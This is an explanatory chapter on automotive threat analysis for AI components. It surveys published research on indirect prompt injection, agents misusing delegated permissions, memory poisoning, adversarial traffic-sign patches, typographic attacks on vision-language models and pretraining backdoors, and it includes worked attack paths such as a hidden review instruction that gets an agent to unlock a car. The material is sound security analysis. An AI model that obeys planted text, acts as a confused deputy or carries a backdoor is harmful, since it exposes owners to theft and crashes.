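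For example, a backdoor attack on a classifier requires the capability to add examples with a hidden trigger to the training data and, later, to make limited changes to the model's input. For the face-matching camera, the trigger might be a patterned scarf. If outsiders can't get pictures into the training set, the scarf has no effect and the attack is out of scope. If the carmaker later retrains the model on pictures from customers' cars, the attack comes back into scope under the same knowledge base entry.

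An attacker's capabilities usually weaken as they pass from one asset to another. An attacker who can rewrite a tool's description controls only part of the context that contains it. Someone who controls the training data can influence the model but can't set its weights. Tracing this loss keeps the analyst from assuming that one breach gives an attacker full control of every asset.

The method's main attraction is that the team can reuse its earlier work. When researchers publish a new attack, the team adds one entry to the knowledge base and compares it with the capabilities already recorded there. The method also suits a carmaker that can't see inside a model it rents, because the analysis relies on assumptions at the model's boundary instead of an inspection.

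Its asset types are less complete than its list of capabilities, with no separate type for permissions, credentials or the user's trust. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, in their example of an agent that writes and compiles software, add the agent's credentials, its execution environment and the user's code to the assets. An analyst who adopts the eight types should therefore also use the conventional asset list.

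In the most useful attack path from the same example, the attacker publishes a malicious software package under the name of one that a company uses internally. The agent adds the package by name without specifying the company's private source, and the build tool downloads the public version. The attack requires both the agent's right to edit the project file and its right to start a build. The Intel team argues that a traditional analysis would concentrate on the execution environment and miss the full path, but they did not test this by running one on the same agent. Their other example, a system that answers questions from a company's documents, also illustrates the method without measuring how well it works.

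### Adapting STRIDE

An analyst who uses STRIDE goes through a diagram of the system and checks each component and data flow against the six threat types.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, keep the six types and give each a new meaning for AI:

| STRIDE type | Conventional example in the car | Meaning in STRIDE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A device on the CAN bus poses as a control unit | A false service poses as a trusted model |
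| Tampering | Somebody alters an unlock message | Somebody poisons the training data or the model |
| Repudiation | The log doesn't show who opened the car | Nobody can trace an output to the data behind it |
| Information disclosure | A thief reads past journeys from a stolen unit | An attacker recovers training data by questioning the model |
| Denial of service | A device floods the bus | Costly inputs use up the model's computing power |
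| Elevation of privilege | A guest's phone gains the owner's rights | A user gets the model to ignore its safety rules |

The right-hand column covers threats that the middle one omits, but an analyst needs both. A car with an agent still has a CAN bus, and an analyst who reads "spoofing" only as a false model service would overlook the forged unlock message. The new meaning of elevation of privilege is also too narrow for an agent. In the courier's trick, the agent uses a right it already had on behalf of the wrong person, without breaking a safety rule or gaining a new right.

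Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on one chatbot in a sandbox. The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model, answered questions about a fictional company and read customers' emails. They sent it 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five categories, and repeated each prompt three times. The attacks succeeded 80 per cent of the time. After they stripped markup from retrieved documents and marked the emails off from the instructions, the rate fell to 15 per cent.

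The drop is better evidence about those two protections than about the threat list. A test of the list would have compared the threats that different analysts found with and without it. The figures are also less exact than they look, because each category had 30 responses and three of the ten published category rates (85, 75 and 15 per cent) don't correspond to a whole number of responses.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six STRIDE types and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe use of tools and interference with the model's reasoning. This seems the better arrangement for a car, because existing STRIDE analyses stay valid and the analyst only has to ask one more question at each point. The drawback is that the seventh type mixes causes with effects. A prompt injection is an attacker's action, and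 an unsafe tool call is often its result, so analysts may disagree on whether to count the two as one threat or separately.

ASTRIDE also automates the search for threats. Three image-reading models identify possible threats from a diagram of the system, and a language model combines their results. Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 software-generated diagrams. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram, but afterwards it also found poisoned context and unsafe tool use. The team claims better accuracy but publishes sample predictions instead of an accuracy score, and acknowledges signs that the models fitted the training diagrams too closely.

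Readers can easily confuse these methods with an older, different STRIDE-AI, which Mauri and Damiani published in 2021 for finding weaknesses in machine-learning assets such as datasets. Bandara and colleagues include it in their reference list.

### Layers and levels of automation

MAESTRO divides an agent's system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem (everyone and everything the agent deals with). The analyst looks for threats in each layer, then for ways a problem in one layer could spread to others. For the car's agent, the analyst would consider the rented model separately from the software that plans the agent's actions, even if both run on the same server.

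In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) applied the layers to an agent they had built to monitor a computer network. They listed ten threats, scored each from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and exploitability, and multiplied the three scores. Resource exhaustion got the maximum of 27. Interference with the model's step-by-step reasoning, exploitation of its planning, and sabotage through other agents each got 18. Tampering with memory got 12.

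They tested the top threat by replaying a recorded denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets per second. The agent normally updated its dashboard every 7 to 8 seconds, and under attack the interval rose to about 13 seconds, though another passage in the paper describes a thirteenfold delay. They also altered the log file that served as the agent's memory, and again report slower updates and a higher computing load. Both tests show that the agent is vulnerable, but the first is weak evidence that MAESTRO is useful, because an analyst using plain STRIDE would also have listed denial of service.

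The layers also sort threats less cleanly than the diagram suggests. Zambare and colleagues assign each threat to a primary layer in two tables, and four of the ten assignments differ. For example, memory tampering belongs to the foundation model in one table and to the agent framework in the other. These differences hardly matter if the layers only remind an analyst where to look, but they matter more if a company uses the layers to decide which team or supplier has to fix the problem.

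*TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard analysis with privacy goals, the vehicle's level of automation on SAE's scale, and a measure of how far the result depends on the experts' own judgement. At level 4, a car drives itself under limited conditions, and an operator in the car or at a distance can still bring it to a safe stop after an attack on its sensors. At level 5, the car has to stop safely after such an attack without an operator's help.

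An earlier extension, TARA+, considered how well a driver could control the situation, which does not help with a driverless car. Privacy also needed attention, because the impact formula that Benyahya and colleagues start from counts safety and financial harm ten times as much as operational and privacy harm. A severe loss of privacy therefore weighs no more than a safety impact one severity level lower.

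TARA 2.0 was demonstrated on the processing unit of a level 4 vehicle's driving system. It does not cover language-model agents, but the idea behind the automation level also applies to them. For example, a person has time to stop an unlock command only if it waits for the owner's tap instead of taking effect immediately.

### Public lists and what they are for

Two organisations maintain the lists that analysts consult most often. One is OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security and is known for its Top 10 of web application risks. It also has a Top 10 for applications built on large language models, and in December 2025 it published another for agentic applications. The agentic list includes hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and the exploitation of people's trust in an agent, so it covers several assets that the web list leaves out.

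A Top 10 is most useful as a check near the end of threat identification, when the analyst goes through the entries and records why each does or doesn't apply. The ranking reflects many products, so it doesn't show how the risks rank in a particular car. Such a list also doesn't include a procedure. Zambare and colleagues object that the language-model list presents vulnerabilities separately, without showing how a threat moves through an agent's memory, planning and tools.

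MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against computer systems, and ATLAS, its counterpart for AI. ATLAS arranges techniques by their role in an attack, from reconnaissance to final impact, so it is more useful for attack path analysis than for finding assets. An analyst can take an attack and check whether each step would work on the car. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that this requires a new analysis for every attack and knowledge of parts of the system that a supplier may keep closed. They still recommend using ATLAS together with their own method. MITRE revises both catalogues, so the analysis should record which version the team used.

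A recent product assessment shows what happens when the lists don't match the product. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small company in Cyprus assessed SEUXDR, its own security-monitoring product. SEUXDR collects logs from customers' computers and raises alerts. In its AI Actions component, a language model reads the alerts and chooses a response, which software on the affected computer carries out. This makes the component an agent with considerable power over customers' computers.

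The team of six engineers divided the product into four components and used three established methods. They applied STRIDE to the data flows of the dashboard, gateway and central manager, the OWASP Top 10 to the web interfaces, and ATT&CK to the channel through which the product acts on customers' computers. According to Koutidis and colleagues, none of these methods covers the threats specific to AI Actions, which they list as unsafe autonomous actions, model drift, escalation of privileged actions and manipulation of prompts. The team had to infer these threats from the safeguards against them in the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security controls with a family for AI and autonomous technologies.

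The final register had 30 risks. Only four concerned AI and autonomous operation, but that area needed 14 of the 65 controls, as many as any other. The team rated the risk of unexpected AI behaviour as critical.

The case shows that a competent security company can apply three respected methods and still have nothing in its register about the component most likely to surprise it. We can't conclude from this that STRIDE fails to find threats to agents, because the team describes using it on the conventional parts and does not report a systematic attempt on AI Actions, where "escalation of privileged actions" looks much like STRIDE's elevation of privilege. The team also chose OWASP's web list and ATT&CK rather than the AI lists from the same organisations. The case covers only one product, assessed by people who also sell it.

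### The draft European standard

The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to support the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. If it becomes a harmonised standard, manufacturers of high-risk AI systems will have a list with legal weight, because a product that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, submitted the draft to their members for comment on 7 May 2026. The text can still change, and a standards catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

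Under the CEN-CENELEC draft, a provider determines the system's circumstances and assets, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, and then selects and tests measures. A mandatory annex lists AI-specific assets. The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards and does not set up a separate risk management process, so a manufacturer would add the results to its existing analysis.

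The draft deals at length with poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause errors, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. It has separate clauses for each on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. Threats to generative models, including language models, share a single clause of about a page, although the definitions include direct and indirect prompt injection. This balance suits a face-matching camera better than an agent with a dozen tools. The draft also focuses on malicious third parties and leaves an agent's own mistakes to other parts of the AI Act.

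### How complete the lists are

Public lists contain only attacks that somebody has already thought of, so they are best for reminding a team of known problems. To find new combinations in a particular product, the team has to examine the product itself. An analyst can guard somewhat against missing threats by pairing every asset with every property, including authorised scope, and giving a reason for each pair that has no threat listed. This shows a reviewer where the team stopped looking, though it doesn't guarantee that the analysis is complete.

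Language models can now do part of the search. In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that proposes attack paths for a whole vehicle, drawing on 12,786 published software vulnerabilities and 140 reports of car security incidents. They tested it against four documented attacks, on a Jeep Cherokee, a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan Leaf and a BMW i3. For each test, they removed that incident from the system's sources and withheld the car's make and model, so the language models had to work out possible attacks from the car's architecture.

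Over 320 runs with eight language models, Pi and colleagues consistently found that the models could produce a scenario at the level of tactics, such as getting in over Bluetooth and then crossing the gateway to the control units. A human expert still had to supply the details that make such an attack work. A language model did the scoring, and the models may have recognised famous attacks even though the names were missing. The tests covered only conventional routes, such as cellular links, Bluetooth and USB, so they don't show whether the system would find an attack through an assistant's context.

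*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence from practice. Their system, DefenseWeaver, takes a detailed description of a vehicle's components, builds attack trees and rates the risk. In four commercial car projects it found 11 attack paths that penetration testers confirmed and the manufacturers and suppliers then fixed. The team also compared its attack trees with those of human experts in six assessments, two of them outside the car industry. By the team's own scoring, DefenseWeaver's trees scored about twice as high on novelty and 44 per cent higher on fit to the actual configuration, with slightly more redundancy. The experts had overlooked unusual attacks and carried over assumptions from other systems.

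The eleven confirmed paths show that DefenseWeaver finds real problems, but not how many it misses. The user still has to supply the threat scenario, including what the attacker wants, where the attack ends and where it could begin. Yang and colleagues have automated finding the route between those points. If nobody writes down that the agent might unlock the car on a stranger's instruction, DefenseWeaver can't build a tree for that threat.

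## How can an attacker steer the component through what it reads and senses?

The courier in the earlier example steered the agent with an ordinary message. This works because a language model receives the vendor's instructions, the owner's request, a web page and the result of the last tool call as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and computes its next output from all of them.

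Vendors mark where each part of the input begins and train their models to give some parts priority. The markers influence the output but don't restrict it. A programmer can pass a database the command and the customer's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trace prompt injection to this missing separation. They report the view that designers should build systems that withstand some confusion between data and instructions, because preventing it entirely may be impossible.

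The agent's work makes it even harder to separate instructions from data. An owner who says "check my messages and sort out the delivery" wants the agent to act on what the courier wrote, so an agent that ignored every request in a message couldn't do the job.

The TARA therefore has to list as an interface each type of content that can reach the model's context. For the car's agent, this includes messages, calendar invitations, web pages, contact names, song titles, tool descriptions and tool results. If the model accepts images, it also includes anything in the camera's view. For each interface, the analyst records who can write to it and which tools the agent can use after reading it. If the calendar accepts invitations from anyone, any stranger with the owner's email address can reach the agent, even if the calendar software is secure.

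### From a web page to an open car

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the component reads, and the component follows them as if its user had given them.

1. The thief posts a review of the car park with an instruction for AI agents hidden in it.
2. A car owner asks the agent to find parking near a theatre. The agent's software fetches the page and copies the review into the context.
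3. The model follows the hidden instruction and produces a tool call to unlock the car once it has parked there.
4. The agent's software checks that the call has the right form and that the agent may use the unlock tool. Both checks pass, and the control unit attaches a valid authentication code to the unlock message.
5. The thief, who is waiting in the car park, empties the car.

The thief never connects to the car and doesn't need to know who owns it. The attack fails if the software drops the hidden text, if the model doesn't follow it, or if the unlock tool requires the owner's confirmation. The analyst can treat each of these points as a separate step in the attack path. How often a model follows the hidden instruction varies widely between models and attacks, which makes the path hard to rate.

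As in the courier's trick, every part of the software works as designed. An analyst who starts from a database of published vulnerabilities may find no entry for this attack, and there may be no faulty line of code to patch. To find the attack path, the analyst has to follow the data flows from each outside source to each tool.

An attacker can also mislead the agent without giving it instructions. Xu and colleagues describe a separate mechanism in which the attacker supplies false evidence that leads the agent to the wrong conclusion. A fake notice that a car park has closed could send the owner to another one where the thief is waiting. A filter that searches for commands would find nothing, because the notice contains only a false statement.

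### How the attacker borrows the agent's permissions

The agent had a right to unlock the car that the thief lacked, which made it what security engineers call a confused deputy, a term that dates from 1988. Such a program holds authority on behalf of one person, and somebody else induces it to use that authority. Xu and colleagues point out that the danger grows when an agent's permissions are broader or last longer than its task requires. For example, an agent that has to open the boot once for a courier but keeps the owner's full login all year gives an attacker far more access than the task needed.

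*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) explains that harm can come from a combination of actions that are each authorised, so checking each tool call against the agent's permissions doesn't solve the problem. For example, an agent may be allowed to read its owner's calendar and to send messages. If it does both on a stranger's instruction, it can tell a burglar that the family is away until Sunday.

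An analyst who reviews the tools one at a time will miss this, so it helps to review them in pairs, especially a tool that reads private data together with one that sends data out. An agent with ten tools has 45 pairs, which a team can go through by hand.

### How memory makes the effect last

Many agents store notes about the user's preferences and earlier tasks, and their software copies relevant notes into later contexts. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false or hostile note into this store. The note remains even if the user deletes the message that planted it. If the software doesn't record where each note came from, the model receives the planted note in the same form as the user's real preferences.

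According to Chu, who reviewed 116 papers, a planted entry can take effect weeks later in an unrelated session, with nothing unusual to detect either when it is planted or when it takes effect. Chu cites one experiment in which researchers used only ordinary queries and succeeded in planting entries 98.2 per cent of the time. That figure covers only the planting. For the attack to cause damage, the agent must also retrieve the entry later and act on it. Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks across sessions, so there is little evidence on how often the full attack succeeds.

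*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a complete attack path on OpenClaw, an agent that users install on their own computers. The agent ran in its default configuration, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as its model and a connection to a public Discord channel. A stranger posted an image containing a line of text. The agent read the text and used its own permission to write files to overwrite its tool notes, a file it treats as trusted. When the stranger later asked it to run a program, the altered notes led it to skip the usual security prompts.

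In TARA form, the mechanisms so far give these threat scenarios for the car:

| Mechanism | Asset and property | Cause | Damage scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Context, integrity | The model follows a stranger's text as if it were the owner's request | A thief empties the parked car |
| False evidence | Facts the agent looks up, integrity | The agent plans from a false notice | The owner parks where a thief is waiting |
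| Borrowed permissions | Calendar and message tools, authorised scope | The agent uses the owner's rights for a stranger's purpose | A burglar learns when the house is empty |
| Memory poisoning | Stored memory, integrity | A false entry remains after the session in which somebody planted it | The car opens for the thief on several occasions, weeks later |

The table leaves out how the hostile text arrives, because that belongs in the attack path. An email, a web page and an image can all lead to the first scenario. The easiest path sets the feasibility rating, so filtering email alone doesn't lower the rating.

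### Changing what a camera sees

An attacker can choose what a perception model outputs, even though the model doesn't follow instructions. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong, usually through a change that a person would overlook or dismiss.

A simplified model shows why small changes are enough. Suppose the score for "stop sign" is a weighted sum of pixel values,

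s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is the brightness of a pixel and each w is a weight learned in training. An attacker who changes every pixel by a small amount ε, always in the direction that lowers the score, reduces it by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). With 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.02 per pixel, the score falls by 2. That may put another class ahead, although no single pixel has changed much. Real models are more complicated than a weighted sum, but an attacker who has the weights can still calculate which way to push each pixel.

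On a road, the attacker uses a patch, such as a printed sticker, to change a small area of the camera's image strongly, because they can't edit its pixels one by one. They optimise the patch's pattern over many distances, angles and lighting conditions so that it still works as the car approaches. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) credits Eykholt and colleagues with the first study of this kind on traffic-sign classifiers, in which printed black-and-white stickers misled the model.

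Projected light can have the same effect without anyone touching the sign, because it changes the brightness values the camera records. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) covers attacks that use near-infrared light, which people can't see but some cameras can detect.

Carmakers keep their models' weights secret, so an attacker usually optimises the pattern on a similar public model, called a surrogate, and hopes it also works on the car.

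### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack of this type on a commercial system. Later papers reported high success rates, but mostly on research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether the attacks worked on cars that people drive.

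The researchers used four recent car models from leading US brands and two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit. One car recognised both signs and the others recognised one each. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the recognition model, and made one version of each attack with each of two surrogate models. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. They drove past every altered sign three times.

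The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 cases. In the other two, it hid the stop sign from the same car every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks transferred to other models.

Part of the explanation seems to be that the cars keep signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign for one second, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that place. An attack that invents a sign therefore has to work only once, while an attack that hides one has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it.

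Hiding a sign from a car can be much harder than making it see a false one, because the attack must work every time the car could recognise the sign, not just once. If the car has ten independent chances to recognise a sign and an attack works at each with a probability of 0.9, it hides the sign with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An equally reliable attack that invents a sign is almost certain to work at least once. Successive camera images aren't really independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

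Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons and had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had published the code. They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems high, because it counts all of each brand's sales although they tested only one model per brand.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) later supported the point about invented signs. Its method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that a car's recognition system classifies as traffic signs but most people don't. In tests on two production cars, with ten drives per test, false speed limits or "children crossing" signs appeared on the display 97 per cent of the time. In a survey of 121 people, 21 per cent thought the generated images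 contained a real sign.

### From a wrong classification to a wrong manoeuvre

Both studies of commercial cars judged success by what appeared on the display. A false speed limit on the dashboard may mislead a driver, but it doesn't prove that the car would brake. The driving software may also consult a map, wait for several consistent detections or leave the decision to the driver.

The DiffSign study tested whether attacks could make a simulated car stop, with ten drives for each attack. DiffSign stopped the car every time, while the earlier attacks used for comparison never did. One of those earlier attacks had fooled the model it was designed for in 98.6 per cent of digital tests. According to the study, it failed in the simulator mainly because the car recognised the false sign only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision.

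An attack's success rate against a perception model therefore doesn't measure how feasible it is to cause an accident. Fooling the model in one image out of ten may be enough to make the car detect a sign that isn't there, while an attack that works in nine out of ten may still fail to hide a real sign. The analyst needs a separate threat scenario for each attack and has to trace what the car does with the classification.

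### Text that steers a vehicle

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Some experimental robots and drones use one to decide what to do next. An attacker can influence such a model by placing words where the camera will see them, for example on a poster. Researchers call this a typographic attack or a visual prompt injection. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reports that misleading words in the scene reduced accuracy by 26 per cent on average in a benchmark of 99 vision-language models.

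Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, went further and tried to control the vehicle's next action. They assumed an attacker who knows the vehicle's task and the instructions given to its model but can't touch the vehicle or its software. Simply holding up a sign often failed. In one test, the driving model stopped for pedestrians despite the sign, but it drove on when the same word appeared in different colours. The team therefore built a program that searches for effective wording, then for the best colours, size and position.

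Tests of the signs used simulated tasks and two models, GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5 8B. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 92 per cent of cases when a drone had to find a police car, 82 per cent when a car had to choose a manoeuvre, and 73 per cent when a drone had to choose a roof to land on. The rates hardly changed on images that the program had not used in its search. In a flight simulator, a drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but with a sign it landed on a roof covered with debris in 92 per cent of runs.

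In a physical test, the team placed a small robotic vehicle behind another one, so the right decision was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed in about 4 per cent of cases. This rose to 88 per cent with a printed sign on the vehicle ahead and 93 per cent with a sign beside the route. InternVL's rate rose from 17 per cent to 54 per cent with the sign on the vehicle and 42 per cent with the sign beside the route. In one explanation, GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a collision but still chose to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

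*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack with printed text that doesn't require the attacker to know what the user has asked or to try out attacks on the target system. Across ten models, the attack succeeded in 70 to 98 per cent of simulated cases, and in over 80 per cent on a real ground vehicle under varying light, distance and motion blur.

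These rates depend partly on how the researchers posed the task. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies often asked the model an open question, such as which action to take. They instead gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, an explicit user instruction that conflicted with text in the image. The models could read the text but often used it in fewer than 10 per cent of their decisions. Models with better spatial perception followed harmful text more readily than useful warnings.

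Ignoring all text in the scene would also be dangerous. A "turn right" sign may direct the car around a roadblock, or it may be an attacker's poster meant to lead the car off the road. Chang and colleagues call this problem trust boundary confusion. The six existing defences they tested mostly avoided the harmful signs by ignoring the useful ones too.

Chen and colleagues also made the model's task explicit and required a more exact result. Their attack had to make the model reveal private information or produce a valid tool call while the user was asking for something unrelated. The earlier methods they tested succeeded at most 18 per cent of the time on recent commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their own method, which improves the text after each failed attempt, succeeded at least 47 per cent of the time on the commercial models and over 82 per cent on open ones.

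The results are consistent if the difficulty of an attack depends on the output the attacker needs. Swaying a choice between "stop" and "proceed" is easier than producing a tool call in which every argument has to be right. An explicit request from the user also makes the attack harder, but not by enough to rely on as a defense. None of the driving tests used a production car, in which a separate emergency braking system might still stop the vehicle.

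An attacker can also use text to attack availability. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text in a robot's surroundings that makes its model reason for longer, so that even a correct decision may come too late.

The attacks through the camera give four threat scenarios:

| Mechanism | Asset and property | Cause | Damage scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
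| Hidden sign | Sign classification, integrity | The model misses a stop sign with a patch on it | The car enters a junction without stopping and hits another vehicle |
| Invented sign | Sign classification, integrity | The model takes a picture for a stop sign | The car brakes without reason and the car behind hits it |
| Text in the scene | Driving decision, authorised scope | The model treats a poster as a command | The vehicle drives into an obstacle |
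| Slowdown | The model's response, availability | Text in the scene prolongs the model's reasoning | The vehicle reacts too late to a pedestrian |

### How a small distortion grows

A car could contain several AI components, each working from the output of another. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) analyzes a proposed design with two agents. The personal agent talks to the user, remembers preferences and turns requests into goals. The driving-strategy agent combines these goals with information about the road and proposes, for example, a target speed or a lane change. Before a proposal reaches the driving controls, a fixed set of rules checks it against limits such as safe distances, acceleration and traffic law. Neither agent can operate the brakes or steering directly.

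Each layer receives a summary from the one before it. If the perception layer misreads a sign, the driving-strategy agent is told that the speed limit is 40 but receives no information about the strange picture beside the road. It plans a route and speed from that summary, and later decisions build on the plan. Xu and colleagues describe errors growing in the same way within a single agent, where an early mistake changes the information used for the next decision. The final check can't correct the mistake because it tests whether a proposal is physically safe and legal, and driving slowly usually is.

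Eslami and Yu illustrated this with Llama 3.1, an open language model. In the first case, they put a false note in the personal agent's memory saying that a minor fault limited the car to about 45 km/h. Across eight driving situations, the target speed fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h, even when the driver was in a hurry. In the second case, a false message from roadside equipment gave a lower speed limit. The target speed fell from about 90 to 36 km/h in one of the four situations, and from 45 to 9 km/h on a residential street. The safety check accepted all of these speeds.

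The cases are small and no vehicle took part. The agents responded sensibly to what they had been told, since a car with a fault should slow down, so the experiment shows that the check can't detect a false reason. A slow car can still cause harm. In TARA form, an attacker plants a false fault report, which compromises the integrity of the stored memory. The car then travels at 40 km/h in traffic moving at 80, and a lorry runs into the back of it.

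To compare threats, Eslami and Yu rate each one from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) on four scales: its effect on safety, how hard it is to detect, how long it persists, and how far it distorts the user's goals. They add the four ratings. A total of 4–7 is low, 8–10 medium, 11–13 high and 14–16 critical. They do this for 15 threats from an OWASP list, for cars driven by a person or by themselves, and for three levels of agent capability. Four of the threats show the pattern:

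| Threat | Person drives: low / medium / high capability | Car drives itself: low / medium / high capability |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 4 / 9 / 12 | 7 / 12 / 15 |
| Tool misuse | 5 / 9 / 12 | 8 / 12 / 15 |
| Distorted user intent | 6 / 10 / 12 | 9 / 12 / 15 |
| Too many requests for the user to handle | 4 / 8 / 8 | 4 / 7 / 7 |

The first three become more severe as the agent gains capability and as the person gives up driving. The fourth depends on a person being involved, so it rates no higher when the car drives itself.

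The totals are expert judgements, and two of the 90 don't match the ratings beside them. For memory poisoning in a self-driving car with low agent capability, the ratings add up to 6, but the printed total is 7. For malicious code execution in a human-driven car with high agent capability, the ratings add up to 14, which is critical, but the printed total is 13, which is high.

Adding the scores causes a bigger problem, because a threat with a critical effect on safety scores only 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, which is low, if it is obvious, brief and unrelated to the user's goals. ISO/SAE 21434 would rate the impact of a fatal crash as severe even if the attack were easy to detect. The matrix also doesn't measure the attacker's effort, so its totals can't replace a risk value. An analyst can use it to find threats that need another look when an agent gains a tool or the car takes over more of the driving,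 and then rate their impact and feasibility separately.

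## How can the component be compromised through its data, model files and extensions?

An attacker doesn't have to wait until the component is running. A trained model reaches the car through a chain of suppliers, and anyone who interferes early in that chain can compromise it before the owner's first request. For the car in the example, each stage has its own threat scenario:

| Stage | Threat scenario | Damage scenario |
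|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model loses its integrity because its developer collected poisoned web pages | The agent unlocks the car whenever a certain phrase appears |
| Fine-tuning | The model loses its integrity because a contractor supplied poisoned examples | The agent skips the owner's confirmation for anyone who uses a code word |
| Model file | The face-matching model loses its integrity because somebody replaced the file on its way to the carmaker | The car opens for a thief |
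| Hosting | The context loses its confidentiality because an intruder can read the server | A burglar learns when the family is away |
| Updates | An extension loses its integrity because its publisher changed it after a review | The extension sends the car account's login to a thief |
| Extensions and tools | The context loses its integrity because a tool's description contains instructions | The agent unlocks the car when the owner asks about the weather |

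### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the model learns something its developer didn't intend. One possible result is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input and then does what the attacker chose.

Developers train large models on material from the public web, so an attacker can try to get material into the training data by publishing it online. Some image datasets contain links instead of pictures, and an attacker who takes over an expired web address can change the picture behind its link. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) estimates that poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, would cost roughly $60.

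In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and used far more text for the larger ones. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing ordinary text followed by a trigger and then random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger.

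The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

Making a model output gibberish is a very simple goal for an attacker, though. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that Souly and colleagues' result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data.

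A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could affect an agent's actions. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poison looked like ordinary technical writing, such as manuals and notes on software changes, and stated as fact that a certain trigger calls for a certain command. The command downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker can change the script long after training has ended.

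The team tried two triggers. The rare one was a string of ten unusual characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The ordinary one was any file path containing the company name "anthropic", which can appear in a user's own request. With 0.1 per cent of the training tokens poisoned, the finished agents produced the attacker's command for this share of the test prompts:

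| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 tries produced the command, so the chance of success on a single try is lower than 92.7 per cent. The average per try could be as low as about 8 per cent, but even that would be enough for an attacker who can reach thousands of cars.

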